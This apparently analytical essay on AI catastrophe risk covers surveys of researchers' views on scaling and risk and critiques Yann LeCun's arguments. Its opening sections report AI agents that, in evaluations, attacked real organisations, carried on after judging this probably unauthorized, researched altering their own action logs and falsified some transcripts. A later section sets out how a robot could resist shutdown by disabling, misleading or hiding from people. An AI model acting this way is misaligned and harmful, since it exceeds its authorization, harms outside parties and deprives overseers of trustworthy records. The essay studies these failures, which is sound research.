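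After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

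Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or other production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It is encouraging that a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic points out that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison.

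### Whether these were security failures

Some people blame the incidents mainly on bad engineering. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a similar point. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first unauthorized message on 12 May, 68 days before the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack. One team noticed such messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in July didn't understand what was happening.

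The tests also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on those products would have detected the attack. Thaman's results support the general idea that engineering helps. When he closed the obvious loopholes in his tasks, cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models solved about as many tasks as before.

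There is no sign of malice either. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic considers its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the tests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but its models had some reason to think they were in a simulation.

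The reply is that weak security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, and then joined in. Agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The absence of malice isn't very reassuring, because instrumental convergence doesn't require malice.

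Both readings are right about OpenAI's case, since the agents wouldn't have attacked anyone if they had given up on impossible tasks or been unable to reach the internet. But containment may not last as well as the other remedy, because a sandbox has to withstand whatever the next model can do. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

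### How far this is from a catastrophe

The incidents show that AI agents can harm outsiders without AGI or further scaling. Someone who thinks language models have peaked should still expect more such harm, since people can run existing models in larger numbers and with less care than OpenAI took. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

The incidents don't show that a permanent loss of control would follow. Of the five steps in the case for catastrophe, they are relevant mostly to misalignment and to whether people correct it in time, and they provide little evidence about decisive power. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down when many of their runs ended. OpenAI stopped the remaining tests after its alert on 19 July. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape.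 To take control permanently, agents would have to keep running on computers that their developers couldn't switch off, acquire money and hardware, and defeat a determined effort to remove them, and the July attack didn't test whether they could do any of this.

How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent should raise it to about 9.5 per cent if an attack like the one in July is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. If careless testing of capable agents would make such an attack equally likely in either world, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent.

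The risk also depends on how developers respond to incidents. OpenAI delayed some of its training and isolated its agents more strictly, and Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Failures that people notice and survive may therefore lower the risk, provided that agents' ability to hide failures doesn't improve faster than developers' ability to detect them.

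## Surveys: whether researchers who believe in scaling expect catastrophe

If people fear an AI catastrophe because they believe in scaling, researchers who believe in scaling should be more afraid than those who don't. A survey can test this only if it asks the same people about both scaling and catastrophe and compares each person's answers. Two surveys asked something close to both questions, although neither set out to make this comparison.

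### The NLP survey of 2022

Half a year before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, whether they agreed with 32 statements. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

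Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up established techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. But 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

These totals already tell us something. Even if every believer in scaling also found a catastrophe plausible, believers would account for only 17 of the 36 percentage points. So at least 19 per cent of respondents found a catastrophe plausible without agreeing about scaling, and they were more than half of everyone who found it plausible. (Both percentages leave out people who didn't take a side, who were fewer than a fifth of respondents on every question. Allowing for them, the share could be as low as about 40 per cent.)

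We can't tell from the totals whether believers were more worried than everyone else, so we need the correlation between the two answers. Michael and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation for every pair of statements, which measures how closely people's rank on one answer, from disagree to agree, matches their rank on the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that people who agree more with one statement tend to agree neither more nor less with the other.

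The paper lists the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey. The strongest, at 0.43, is between the views that private firms have too much influence and that the field focuses too much on scale, and the weakest are at 0.28. The pairing of scaling with catastrophe isn't on the list, so its correlation can't be much stronger than 0.28 in either direction. With this many respondents, any correlation beyond 0.11 in either direction is statistically significant, so there could be a real but modest link or none at all.

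The next table shows roughly what that leaves open. It treats every answer as yes or no, which the survey's own calculation didn't do.

| If the correlation was | Believers in scaling who found catastrophe plausible | Everyone else who found it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| +0.28 | 66% | 30% |
| +0.11 | 48% | 34% |
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| −0.11 | 24% | 38% |
| −0.28 | 6% | 42% |

We know very little about the people who believed in scaling, since there were only about 55 of them. But roughly a third of the people who rejected scaling found a catastrophe plausible, whatever the correlation was (see the right-hand column).

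### Which opinions went together

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for larger groups of opinions. The method treats each respondent as a point in a space with one dimension for every answer (101 here, including facts such as job and country). It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a component. Each answer has a loading on each component, a number that is far from zero if the answer varies strongly along that direction.

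The largest component, which Michael and colleagues named "Scaling Maximalism", accounts for 11.7 per cent of the variation. People at one end think that language models understand language, that the field doesn't focus too much on scale, that its carbon footprint isn't a major concern, and that linguistic theory won't be necessary. Fear of catastrophe isn't among the component's five strongest loadings. It has a loading of 0.25 on a smaller component, "Deep Learning Pessimism", which accounts for 5.2 per cent of the variation. That component also includes the opinions that research on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track, that most NLP research is dubious science, and that the field won't do the world much good.

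The component analysis is too limited to show that the worried people were the pessimists about deep learning, which would be the reverse of what the scaling story predicts. Michael and colleagues print only the five strongest loadings for each component, so the catastrophe statement could have a loading of nearly 0.26 on "Scaling Maximalism" and still not appear. Even the statement that scaling solves practically any problem isn't among the five for that component. The four largest components together cover only about 26 per cent of the variation, and Michael and colleagues warn against using them to reason about individuals.

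Another of their results gives the scaling story more support. The 57 per cent of respondents who thought that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI were more likely than the rest to find a catastrophe plausible. But someone who thinks AGI still needs two new ideas could also call this work a significant step. The result therefore links worry to a belief that the field was getting closer to AGI, but not necessarily to a belief that scaling would be enough to reach it.

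People who didn't expect NLP to do good in future were also more likely to find a catastrophe plausible (60 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those who expected it to). That gap may reflect how people feel about technology in general more than how they think AI works.

### What the respondents were agreeing to

Neither statement quite matches the question here. Respondents could reject the statement about scaling if they thought of just one important application that scaling couldn't handle. Half of the respondents thought that at least one problem would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, but some of them may still have expected a scaled-up model to be generally intelligent. So 17 per cent is probably too low an estimate of the share who accepted the scaling hypothesis.

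The statement about catastrophe is even looser. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the team, reported that people had understood it in very different ways. Some had in mind a system that makes a mistake in conditions unlike its training and causes a weapons launch. That could happen with a mediocre AI and a badly designed warning system, so it requires neither AGI nor misalignment, and it need not end in extinction or a permanent loss of control.

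The word "plausible" is also ambiguous. A commenter on the post pointed out that one person might take it to mean a chance of at least 1 per cent, and another only that they would accept the plot in a film. Other respondents had the opposite complaint, that the comparison to nuclear war was too strong, and would have agreed to something milder.

The sample wasn't random either. Michael and colleagues estimate that they reached about 5 per cent of the people who qualified. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of the members of the field's main association, and 37 per cent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

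Respondents also guessed how others would answer. On average they expected 47 per cent to agree with the statement about scaling, nearly three times the real figure and the largest error in the survey. At least among these researchers, belief in scaling was too rare to explain most of the worry about AI, though anyone judging from public discussion in 2022 would have thought otherwise.

### Field's survey and the seven safety researchers

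Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked questions closer to ours. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

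Only 27 per cent of the respondents agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, but 77 per cent thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of the sample must therefore have thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing paradigms could produce AGI.

Forty-two per cent also agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", even though 77 per cent saw a need for concern. These figures add up to 119, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both. Presumably they were thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI.

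Field also gives average ratings for three professional groups:

| Group | Existing paradigms can produce AGI | Catastrophic risks are overstated | AGI is too far away to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 3.57 | 1.57 | 1.86 |
| Academics | 2.40 | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| Industry | 2.29 | 3.57 | 2.93 |

The first two columns look like strong evidence that belief in scaling and fear of catastrophe go together. Safety researchers are the most likely to think existing methods are enough and by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. Industry researchers are at the opposite end on both questions.

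Averages for groups can mislead, though. The covariance of two ratings *x* and *y*, which measures how far they move together, splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y)=\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{cov}_g(x,y)+\sum_g w_g\,(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})$$

Here *w* is each group's share of the sample, and the bars mark averages. The left-hand sum measures how the ratings vary together within each group. The right-hand sum depends only on how far the groups' averages are from the overall average.

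Suppose that within each group, people's views of existing paradigms are uncorrelated with their views of the risks. The left-hand sum is then zero, but the group averages alone still produce an overall correlation of about −0.13 between the two statements. That figure depends on the mix of respondents, even if nobody's opinions change. It would be practically zero without the safety researchers, and about −0.29 in a sample made up half of safety researchers and half of academics.

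The survey also included very few safety researchers: 9.3 per cent of the sample, which would be about ten of the 111 people. Every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths (3.57 is 25/7 and 1.57 is 11/7), so it seems that only seven of them rated these statements. If one of the seven had answered 1 instead of 5, the group's average would have been more than half a point lower. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. People on the same fellowship have probably read the same essays and discussed these questions with each other, so their answers are hardly independent.

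People who work on AI safety unsurprisingly think AI is dangerous, but the survey averages don't show whether their belief in scaling caused that worry. They may have joined the field because they expected AGI soon from existing methods, in which case it did. Or they may have been worried first and picked up their views on scaling from colleagues.

### What divided Field's respondents

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a tool and tend to think that future AI won't have goals of its own, that we can always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field's network of the most strongly linked statements doesn't include the one about existing paradigms.

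That is only indirect evidence, because a real link may be too weak to appear in the diagram. But it suggests that these people disagreed about risk mostly because they disagreed about what advanced AI will be like and whether anyone will be able to stop it. In terms of the five steps of the case for catastrophe, they were arguing more about misalignment, power and correction than about which method will lead to AGI.

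Field himself stresses knowledge of the subject, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. He may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read the arguments. Safety researchers, who know the jargon and don't think the risks are overstated, would also contribute to the correlation.

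An experiment might show which belief came first, which a correlation can't. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. One came from Stuart Russell, one from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues from scaling more directly than almost anything else. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If arguments from scaling are what frighten people, readers of Aschenbrenner should have become more worried than readers of the magazine article.

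Opinions moved slightly towards concern after the reading, and the four passages had similar effects. One participant complained about people who "extrapolate naively from a graph". Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading an extract for a few minutes is also a weak test of an argument that people usually absorb over months.

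When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs". The first respondent treats doubt about the current approach as a reason not to worry, but if the second is right, that doubt doesn't answer the warnings, because they aren't only about LLMs. The survey had 111 respondents and no question that separates these positions, so we can't tell how many people hold each.

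### Surveys that asked only one of the questions

The most quoted figure on scaling comes from a survey in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's presidential panel report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question covered all current approaches. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, though anyone who doubts every current approach presumably doubts language models too. The 76 per cent also isn't comparable with Field's 27 per cent who agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI, because one person could consistently believe that current approaches can produce AGI but are unlikely to.

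*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post, reports that the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. It also reports that 77 per cent put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both this question and the one about scaling, at least 53 per cent doubted scaling and also chose the more cautious priority. But respondents could prefer an acceptable balance of risks and benefits without expecting a disaster.

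*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the usual source on risk. It reports the forecasts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AlexChalk (2025) notes in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that their median estimate was about a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. According to Field's summary, roughly 40 per cent of the respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance.

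Such surveys find that three-quarters of researchers doubt scaling and that many fear catastrophe. Together, these results don't establish that doubting scaling is compatible with fearing catastrophe, or that the fearful researchers are the quarter who believe in scaling, although people sometimes draw one of these conclusions.

To see why, suppose both surveys had questioned the same 100 people, of whom 24 thought scaling might work and 40 put the risk above 10 per cent. With these totals, all 24 could be among the 40. The correlation would then be about 0.7, and only 16 of the 76 people who doubted scaling would be worried. But the totals would be the same if none of the 24 were among the 40, in which case the correlation would be about −0.5 and 40 of the 76 doubters would be worried.

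In reality the problem is worse, because the surveys questioned different people at different times. Grace and colleagues' survey took place in October 2023, well before the AAAI report, and neither sample was drawn at random from a common list. So we can't conclude, as we could with the NLP survey, that some people must have held both views.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of 2,778 researchers, has run the survey several times. The group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, and its results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

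Repeating the questions shows how overall opinion changes, but comparing trends in two averages has the same weakness as comparing two totals. If researchers on average come to expect AGI sooner and also become more worried, the people who now expect it sooner might not be the ones who became more worried.

### Asking people what would change their minds

In a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg and colleagues compared concerned and sceptical forecasters. The study comes closer than a correlation to showing whether one belief depends on another, because it concerns what people would conclude from new evidence rather than which opinions they hold together.

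Their disagreement about timing could depend on scaling. But if the concerned forecasters' worry rested mainly on scaling, evidence that capabilities had stalled should reassure them a good deal, and progress in capabilities mostly wasn't a strong crux. These forecasters had agreed to argue with each other at length, so researchers who have thought about the subject only briefly may have simpler reasons for their views.

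### What a better survey would ask

Even a perfect measurement of the correlation between belief in scaling and fear of catastrophe wouldn't show how much anyone's fear depends on scaling. A believer in scaling might put the chance of AGI this century at 90 per cent, but the chance that it ends in catastrophe at only 20 per cent, because language models imitate people and may be fairly easy to control. A doubter might put the chance of AGI at 60 per cent, but expect it to come from an unfamiliar kind of system with a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Both would then put the overall chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent. A survey of such people would show no correlation, although they all think the risk depends heavily on how AGI is built.

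A strong correlation between believing in scaling and expecting catastrophe may also arise only because people who spend time together adopt each other's opinions.

So a survey should ask each person for the separate numbers:

- How likely is it that scaled-up versions of existing methods will produce AGI by 2050?
- If they don't, how likely is it that some other method will produce AGI by 2050?
- If AGI comes from scaled-up existing methods, how likely is it to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control?
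- How likely is that if AGI comes from another method?

The question would need to define "existing methods" and "AGI", since Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and AAAI's phrase "current approaches" is vague. Asking it again with 2100 in place of 2050 would show how much of each person's answer is due to delay.

These numbers are enough to calculate how far a respondent's estimate of the risk would fall if scaling were certain to fail. The fall would be quite different for the believer and the doubter above, even though they agree on the total. The survey could then report how many researchers would lose most of their worry, how many would lose a little, and how many would become more worried, as Byrnes might.

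Survey results need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a later expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario matched reality best. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute reported this as a probability, then corrected its report after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement. The difference matters because NLP researchers' guesses about each other's views on scaling were wrong by 30 percentage points.

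A survey also needs about 780 respondents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. AI Impacts has had more than that, while Field had 111. Organisers should draw names at random from a list of authors and pay enough that uninterested people reply. They should also report results separately for safety researchers, so that readers don't mistake a difference between professions for a link between beliefs.

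It would also help to survey the same people every year. If someone loses faith in scaling but their risk estimate doesn't change, that is better evidence about whether the two beliefs are linked than finding many different people who hold both opinions. Repeated surveys would also let us check whose forecasts deserve attention, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Taken together, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to fine-tune a language model without help. By the end of 2028, we will know which respondents were right to be confident.

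## Yann LeCun and other critics: from doubts about language models to doubts about risk

Surveys of beliefs about scaling and risk seldom record people's reasons, but Yann LeCun has been explaining his in public for years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could endanger humanity, but LeCun isn't worried "at all" about that, according to a 1 October interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

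LeCun's better-known argument is that language models lack a model of the world, the ability to plan and a lasting memory, so they won't reach human-level intelligence and the alarm is premature. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can make goal-seeking machines safe step by step, as they did with aircraft. If scaling worked, the first argument would be no use, but the second would matter just as much.

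### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gave two reasons why scaling wouldn't be enough. First, a language model handles uncertainty by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This approach fails for most of what people see and touch because nobody can list, for example, every possible next frame of a video. Second, a language model has no built-in way to search possible courses of action for the best one. He added that giving such a model a new goal while it runs is "essentially impossible".

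In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika 2026), LeCun also criticized training models on experts' answers. He argued that people can ask an unlimited number of questions, so a model that seemed brilliant may look stupid when somebody words a simple question in an unfamiliar way.

LeCun thinks video could supply what text lacks. He told the RAISE Summit that the internet's public text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that a child's visual cortex receives as much in four years, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The comparison overstates the advantage of video, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and LeCun himself wants machines to discard most of the detail. But if he is right about video, a shortage of text, which Aschenbrenner thought might delay AGI by decades, would not hold back LeCun's method.

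LeCun's language has become harsher since 2022. In December 2025, he said in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that the plan to reach superintelligence by training language models further is "just never going to work".

### How his claims have turned out

LeCun's most famous prediction failed quickly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. Aschenbrenner later pointed out that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year after the interview.

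His argument about errors is better. In a New York Times interview of January 2026, excerpted in *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), he argued that mistakes pile up as tasks get more complex. If every step has the same independent chance *e* of ruining the work, the chance of completing *n* steps is:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model makes an average of one mistake per thousand steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it completes a thousand-step task 37 per cent of the time and a ten-thousand-step task about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the model notices and repairs 99 of every 100, it completes the longer task 90 per cent of the time. METR's measurements fit the case with corrections better. Models still fail more often on longer tasks, but the length of task they can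 complete has kept growing.

In the same interview he said that language models "absolutely cannot" plan. Six months later, OpenAI's agents divided up the work of attacking Hugging Face, which most people would call planning. LeCun uses the word more narrowly, to mean choosing an action by predicting its consequences. He told Manyika that systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are no longer "pure" language models. That distinction may be fair, but it makes his claim as hard to refute as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the scaling hypothesis to be, because a critic can always say that any model that gains the ability to plan is no longer a language model.

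The table gives verdicts, as of autumn 2026, on his more specific claims. The claim about computation comes from Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, and the forecast for 2027 comes from Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a podcast summary.

| LeCun's claim | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No language model will learn that an object moves with the table under it | January 2022 | Failed |
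| Nobody can give a language model a goal while it runs | June 2022 | Failed in practice, since agents now take goals from written instructions |
| Language models can do only very limited reasoning | June 2022 | Failed in maths and programming, unsettled elsewhere |
| They use the same amount of computation for every response | Undated | Failed for models that reason at length before answering |
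| Mistakes pile up on long tasks | January 2026 | Stands, but has not yet set a ceiling |
| They can't plan | January 2026 | Failed if behaviour counts, hard to judge if only the internal method counts |
| No car teaches itself to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can | 2022, repeated February 2026 | Stands |
| They are essentially useless on raw video and sensor data | 2026 | Stands on limited evidence |
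| The industry will recognize that it needs another method by early 2027 | 2026 | Too early to judge |
| Language models won't reach human-level intelligence | 2022 onwards | Too early to judge |

LeCun has conceded part of the point about reasoning. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, but he made an exception for mathematics and software (reported by the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

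The evidence on video comes largely from LeCun's former colleagues. The Decoder describes a Meta study in which V-JEPA, a model that learns from video, understood physics much better than Gemini and Qwen models that handle both images and text, after far less training. LeCun's driving example is harder to dismiss. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) reports that he was still using it in February, four years after it appeared in his position paper.

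So his claims have held up poorly for tasks that people can express in text and well for tasks in the physical world. That makes them a weak basis for reassurance about AI risk, because hacking and AI research happen mostly on computers, and an AI could do them without being able to handle physical tasks.

Some of the remaining faults might even make AI more dangerous. LeCun says that companies are building agents that can't predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). OpenAI's agents, which gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face, are a good example.

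### Human-level AI by another route

LeCun told Manyika there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match people in all domains. So even if he is right about language models, his argument against scaling affects when and how people will build AGI, but not whether they will.

Human-level AI may not be very far away, even by LeCun's estimates. In 2024 he spoke of years, "maybe decades". Digital Watch reports that he thought it possible within 5 to 10 years through some architecture other than language models. At Brown in April 2026 he was more cautious, saying that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. "Premature" is a reasonable word for alarm about a technology fifty years away, but much less so for one that could be ten years away, particularly if nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

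In the earlier formula for total risk, LeCun puts the chance that scaling is enough at about zero, which leaves only the risk from other methods. He is trying to develop such a method himself. After leaving Meta he co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which Fortune (2025) described as an attempt to build systems that understand physics, remember and plan. By April 2026 it had raised more than $1 billion. If he puts the total risk near zero, he must think that human-level AI built this way would almost certainly be safe, and his criticisms of language models don't support that.

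In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun advises people not to listen to chief executives, who profit from making their products sound powerful. He has a similar commercial interest in calling language models a dead end, because his company sells an alternative to them.

### The machine he wants to build

LeCun's 2022 paper describes a machine with six parts:

- A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
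- A world model predicts how that state would change after an action.
- A cost module scores each state by how uncomfortable it is for the machine.
- An actor proposes actions.
- A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- A configurator sets up all the other parts for the task at hand.

To decide what to do, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module scores those states. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the predicted cost. When it can't improve the plan any further, the machine carries out the first action, looks at the world again and makes a new plan. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

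$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = W(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here *a* stands for actions, *s* for states, *W* for the world model and *C* for the cost. The cost has two parts. The intrinsic cost scores the machine's immediate discomfort, and training can't change it. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost.

The world model would use what LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It turns its input into an abstract description and predicts only that, rather than every pixel. He compares this to the gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Training the network to describe and predict at the same time is hard, because it can give every input the same description, which makes prediction trivially easy but useless.

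This design has a safety advantage over a language model. Engineers write the intrinsic cost themselves, so they can at least inspect what they have asked for, which nobody can do with a language model's goals. Bengio has warned that systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden objectives (Fortune, 2026). A written cost addresses part of that problem, though the critic and the actor may still learn things nobody intended.

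But it's also a very pure example of the agent that Omohundro and Russell were worried about, and it closely resembles Byrnes's brain-like AGI.

In the 2022 paper, LeCun suggests drives that the intrinsic cost might include. One is feeling good when energy supplies are full, which he compares to hunger. He had earlier told the BBC that builders wouldn't give robots human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. A drive for full energy supplies wouldn't make a robot want to rule anybody, but it would give the robot a direct reason to keep hold of its power supply, in addition to any reasons that come from its tasks.

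### The robot that fetches coffee

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that makes animals compete for dominance. Most people who fear catastrophe would accept this, because their argument relies on instrumental convergence rather than instinct.

Stuart Russell made this objection in an online argument with LeCun, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, and the person interferes with probability *ε*. The robot's expected reward is therefore 1 − *ε* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It will press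 the button however small *ε* is, even though it has no instinct for survival.

LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out a safeguard. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty *c* for disabling a person. The robot now presses the button only if *ε* is greater than *c*. It never does if *c* is 1 or more, so LeCun is right about this robot. Zador similarly argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful has to account for the risk that people will retaliate.

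A real robot would have more than one way to avoid being switched off, though. It could lock a door, hide, mislead the person or copy itself to another machine. If there are 20 such ways and the designers have a 95 per cent chance of anticipating each one, the chance that they anticipate all 20 is only 36 per cent, and a good planner needs just one that they missed. Richard Mallah, who also took part, said there were too many such caveats to write them all into an objective.

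LeCun also replied that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That argument works for errands, but AMI Labs wants its systems to control industrial processes, which have no natural end. He also proposed a second machine designed only to stop the first, claiming that a specialist always beats a generalist with similar computing power. Bengio replied that the trained critics used in machine learning tend to be biased, so a stronger system might learn to exploit them. Bengio has since proposed a similar guard himself, as he told Wiblin.

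LeCun's best reply was that people will make mistakes and can then correct the objective. Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped maximizing clicks when it saw the harm. Russell thought this proved his own point, because a company full of clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun saw an ordinary mistake that the company had fixed. They disagreed about whether people will always be able to make the correction in time. Bengio feared they wouldn't, because a more capable agent can more easily exploit a badly written objective and does more damage when it does, which leaves less time to react.

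LeCun once said that people were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, and he published a design himself three years later.

### Guardrails, sandboxes and jets

AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". In the planning problem above, a guardrail would rule out any plan that leads to a forbidden state. This works only if the system recognizes the forbidden state in its own predictions, and JEPA deliberately discards detail. If the discarded detail includes a worker standing behind a machine, a rule against hurting workers won't protect that worker.

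Planning also makes small gaps in the guardrail more dangerous. Suppose the guardrail catches 99.9 per cent of harmful plans and the actor considers 10,000 of them. About ten will get through, and because the actor picks the plan with the best score, it will choose one of the ten if they score better than the safe plans. A guardrail that looks excellent on ordinary plans may do much worse against a machine that searches through thousands of options.

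LeCun would say that engineers will find such gaps and close them. In 2019 he compared AI to early jetliners, some of which lost their wings, and in Seoul he said that with proper standards, building AI would be safer than building jets. He expects gradual progress in many fields rather than the sudden arrival of a machine that can take over.

Aviation did become safe in this way. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, pressurized it repeatedly until it cracked, and traced the problem to metal fatigue. Each disaster was terrible, but engineers could still learn from it and design a better aircraft. Investigators could also trust the wreckage as evidence, whereas some of OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter the records of their actions. LeCun's comparison works for AI systems whose failures people can survive and detect. It extends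 to AGI only if progress is gradual enough that the first serious failure still comes from a fairly weak system. That's plausible, but Byrnes and Christiano disagree about it for reasons that have little to do with language models.

The Hugging Face attack was a partial test of LeCun's second argument. He told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable", that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". The first two points are largely fair. The third is close to Russell's long-standing argument that a machine pursuing its stated objective can do great harm without any wish to dominate.

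It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's view in 2019 that instrumental convergence would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them bad objectives without safeguards. He now says that some of the world's leading AI companies build powerful agents without understanding cybersecurity. Those agents are far from superintelligent, and the companies may learn, but he can no longer take competent safeguards for granted.

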